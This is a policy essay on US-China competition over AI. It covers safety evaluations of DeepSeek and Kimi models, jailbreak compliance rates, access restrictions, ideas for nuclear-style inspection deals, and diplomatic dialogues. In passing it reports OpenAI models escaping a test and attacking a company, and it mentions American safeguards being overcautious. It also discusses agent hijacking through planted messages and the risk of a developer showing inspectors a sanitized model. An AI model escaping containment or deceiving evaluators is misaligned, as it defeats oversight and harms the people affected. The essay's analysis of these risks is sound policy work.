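DeepSeek's own safety assessment of R1, published in *Nature* in the same month as CAISI's report, was much more favourable. It rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher with DeepSeek's external filter. CAISI tested a newer version of R1 without that filter and compared it with American models, the newest of which came out 15 months after that version of GPT-4o. Both assessments could be accurate if American safeguards had improved in the meantime.

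The same thing happens with price, where the numbers are easier to compare.

| What the tester measured | DeepSeek model | Comparison model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, by DeepSeek | R1 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | About equal |
| Jailbroken requests obeyed, by CAISI | R1-0528 | American reference models of 2025 | 94% against 8% |
| Cost per solved task, by CAISI | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | From 53% cheaper to 41% dearer |
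| Cost per solved task, by AISI | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 98% cheaper |

CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model of similar quality and price, whereas AISI chose one of the best American models. CAISI's figures show that OpenAI can nearly compete with DeepSeek on price, but a reader who saw only AISI's figure would conclude that no American company can.

The right comparison depends on how the model will be used. For a bank that wants to run a model on its own machines, the relevant comparison is between DeepSeek and gpt-oss, since the bank can't download GPT-5. For a customer of DeepSeek's app, the comparison should include the company's filter, which doesn't come with the downloadable weights.

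A government that wants to know how much danger a new open-weight model adds should compare it with the best open-weight model already available, much as the proposed severity scale for jailbreaks does. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 on one of CAISI's hacking tests, behind GPT-5 at 65.6 but ahead of the open-weight gpt-oss at 42.2. On another it scored 40.0, behind both GPT-5 at 73.5 and gpt-oss at 49.5. It was therefore weak at hacking by American standards, but may still have given attackers something new on the kind of task in the first test.

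### Whether a lead gives time for safety

Supporters of access restrictions argue that a country with a comfortable lead can take the time to be careful. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in November, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

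Mythos Preview is the best evidence that restricting access to a model can give defenders a head start. Anthropic's partners could use the model to find and fix flaws almost a year before a Chinese developer was expected to match it. If Moonshot had published equally capable weights in April, attackers would have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as the defenders.

A company can use its lead over China for more testing only if its nearest competitor, which is usually American, doesn't overtake it in the meantime. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of China and one month ahead of an American rival. If it delays a release by three months for more testing, it will still be four months ahead of China but two months behind the rival. An agreement among American developers or a rule for all of them could solve this. The US government attempted something similar in June when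 it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 after restricting Anthropic's models, though it had given neither company a stable rule to plan around.

A lead also doesn't guarantee that companies will be careful. American companies were about seven months ahead of Chinese companies while their safety frameworks had the weaknesses that the Future of Life Institute found, such as missing limits and audits.

Restrictions that create a lead for American companies can also reduce safety testing by Chinese companies. Asia Society reports that Chinese developers say limits on computing power leave them less for safety tests. The claim is self-serving, and testing takes far less computing than training. But it could be true, because DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most of its customers, and a company that short of chips may well cut whatever earns no money. Any resulting drop in testing would come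 from chip controls. Restrictions on model access have done less to hold Chinese developers back, so they also contribute less to any time the lead provides.

### Whether access can pay for safety commitments

If China wants American technology and the United States wants Chinese developers to adopt safety measures, the two could trade. A Chinese developer would accept safety obligations in return for access to an American product. Similarly, OpenAI changed its privacy practices to get back into the Italian market, and DeepSeek did the same in South Korea, although those companies wanted access to customers rather than to a product.

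The usual model for such a deal is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and opened their nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

Nuclear inspection works because inspectors can measure the dangerous material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant's records show that 100 kilograms came in and 60 went out, inspectors should find 40 on the site. If they find only 30, the missing 10 kilograms are more than enough for a bomb, and the operator has to explain where they went.

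Under a similar deal for AI, Moonshot might get official access to Claude and GPT. In return, it would let a joint team test whether each new Kimi model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it would not release any model that failed. If Moonshot refused a test, the American companies would close its accounts. This penalty is better than the nuclear one in one respect, because Anthropic can cut off access to a model within hours, while a reactor keeps running after its supplier withdraws.

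AI models are much harder to inspect than physical material, because copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing from the original. Moonshot could show inspectors a well-behaved model and keep a more dangerous one for other customers. Inspectors could count chips, but that would show only how much computing a data centre can do, not what it is computing.

Official access to American models is also too weak an incentive to accept inspection. A country without reactors in 1970 might have needed decades to develop them alone, but Moonshot's best model was only four to six months behind when it appeared, and Chinese companies can already buy GPT through offices in Singapore. To make official access valuable, Washington would first have to close the Singapore route and most of the resellers, then make a believable promise to reopen access for those who accepted inspection.

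Because models can be distilled, suppliers would also be helping a competitor. The nuclear trade had the same weakness. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was above all a deal between countries that had the bomb and countries that did not. The United States and China both have advanced AI, so they are more like the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, when each accepted limits on its own weapons in return for limits on the other's. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also reject the Cold War model. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, and would keep export controls and access to American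 models out of the talks.

Nvidia's H200 chip and AI guardrails both came up at the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026), but neither side traded one for the other. In November, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the two leaders met again, and they still reached a limited understanding on military AI. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s anyway, AsiaOne reports, and Washington can't ask for much in return for chips that China is trying to do without. Neither side has yet agreed to anything demanding, however, so the events of 2026 show only that the two countries can make small promises without a concession on chips.

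### Whether separation ends contact

Official contact on AI became more frequent in 2026, although restrictions multiplied in the same months.

| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 14–15 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to begin government talks |
| July 23 | Asia-Pacific digital ministers in Chengdu | Joint statement on promoting digital technology and AI |
| September | US–China trade talks in the United States | First official AI dialogue of Trump's second term |
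| September 23–25 | Xi's state visit to Washington | A channel for AI incidents, and another dialogue planned for November |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions |

China announced the dialogue agreed in May, but the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The two sides also wanted different things from the dialogue. Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from terrorists and other non-state groups. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, wanted countries to "check brakes before setting off", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*. His remark suggests a wider discussion of safety.

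Restrictions on access then gave the two governments a reason to talk. Before the September dialogue, analysts expected Beijing to ask about Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future models, and possible limits on Chinese open-weight models. *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Bessent, who was to lead the American side, complained of finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. American officials also raised distillation in Chengdu in July. The APEC ministers' meeting there had a much broader purpose, and its statement is hardly a safety agreement. According to *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (Wang, 2026), it commits the members to promoting AI in the region.

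The United States had a more practical proposal for September. It wanted American and Chinese developers to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks with AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the countries had planned a separate dialogue on AI but held it within a round of trade talks. Trade officials are less qualified to decide when a model is dangerous than to negotiate tariffs.

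The incident channel agreed that month may be the most useful result. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) confirms that both governments announced it. If an agent like the OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July reached a Chinese hospital's computer systems, the US government could use the channel to explain that it was an accident and help stop the damage. The governments have not published enough detail to judge whether the channel would work quickly enough to do this.

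The Shenzhen results are vaguer. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not start major military actions by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) also reports agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the term is undefined, so it binds neither country. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for coordination on safety.

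The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, failed partly because the two sides sent the wrong people. The Americans brought technical experts, while the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side and objected to American chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' approval will still achieve little beyond opening a channel unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow through. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thought a first meeting might at most produce agreement on terms that remain unsettled, such as what counts as a frontier model.

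### Who tests together

In shared testing, unlike in diplomacy, the separation between the United States and China is nearly complete. In November 2024, government institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded an international network to test advanced AI. China, Russia and India were not among the founders. The members have since run joint tests of models and agents. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to AI measurement, evaluation and science.

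In February 2025, China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Because the association is made up of existing Chinese institutions, foreign institutes find it harder to know whom to deal with. According to Asia Society, none of the 29 founding signatories of China's World AI Cooperation Organization is a major Western democracy. The United States and China therefore each belong to a group that does not include the other.

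The network excluded China from the start, before Anthropic's ownership ban and the June order, so access restrictions did not cause the lack of joint testing with China. They have, however, made joint testing harder to begin. American institutes can download V4 Pro and test it freely, but a Chinese institute has no official way to buy Claude, and American developers can easily dismiss a result obtained through a reseller. The June order did interrupt existing cooperation with an ally, because it covered the British testers who had helped to check Fable 5.

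Unofficial contact has continued under the restrictions. American and Chinese experts published a glossary of AI terms in national security in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the glossary as the kind of modest work that survives political disruption. Scientists from both countries have also met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and a Concordia AI researcher contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* alongside Americans.

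Some in China are interested in going further. Zhou Bowen has proposed that countries recognise each other's test results, and a report linked to China's World Internet Conference called for shared testing tools and a procedure for suspending risky experiments. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

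American security officials could gain from this too. Former officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that talks would give Washington a better view of Chinese advances and weaknesses. The two countries could start with a shared test for agent hijacking, which would protect users in both. The test uses planted messages in a simulated office, so neither side would have to reveal how to make a weapon.

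### Whether excluded users end up with weaker safeguards

People in Belarus who can't sign up for ChatGPT may use DeepSeek instead, which Microsoft estimates has more than half the market there. If they used R1-0528 in 2025 because they couldn't get GPT-5, they were using a model that far more jailbreaks worked on.

Access restrictions have little effect on deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants a model without safeguards can download one in Chicago as easily as in Minsk. A restriction may even help a little if it keeps him from a more capable closed model. The greater harm is to honest users. A small company in Belarus that builds an email assistant on a model with weak protection against hijacking may have its passwords and its customers' data stolen. It could reduce the danger by letting the assistant read messages but not send them, though that removes much of the reason for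 having one.

Lack of access to American models is only one reason companies choose Chinese ones. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models despite having full access to American ones. The company that OpenAI's escaped models attacked turned to a Chinese model because the safeguards on American models were overcautious.

Excluded users can still use an American model, gpt-oss, without anyone's permission. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads in its first month were 10% of R1's and under 5% of gpt-oss's over the same period after release, which means people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1. But gpt-oss is weaker than the best Chinese models. It scored 42.6 on a test of real programming problems, against 56.2 for Kimi K2 Thinking, so a programmer in Minsk would have had to give up a good deal of capability to use it.
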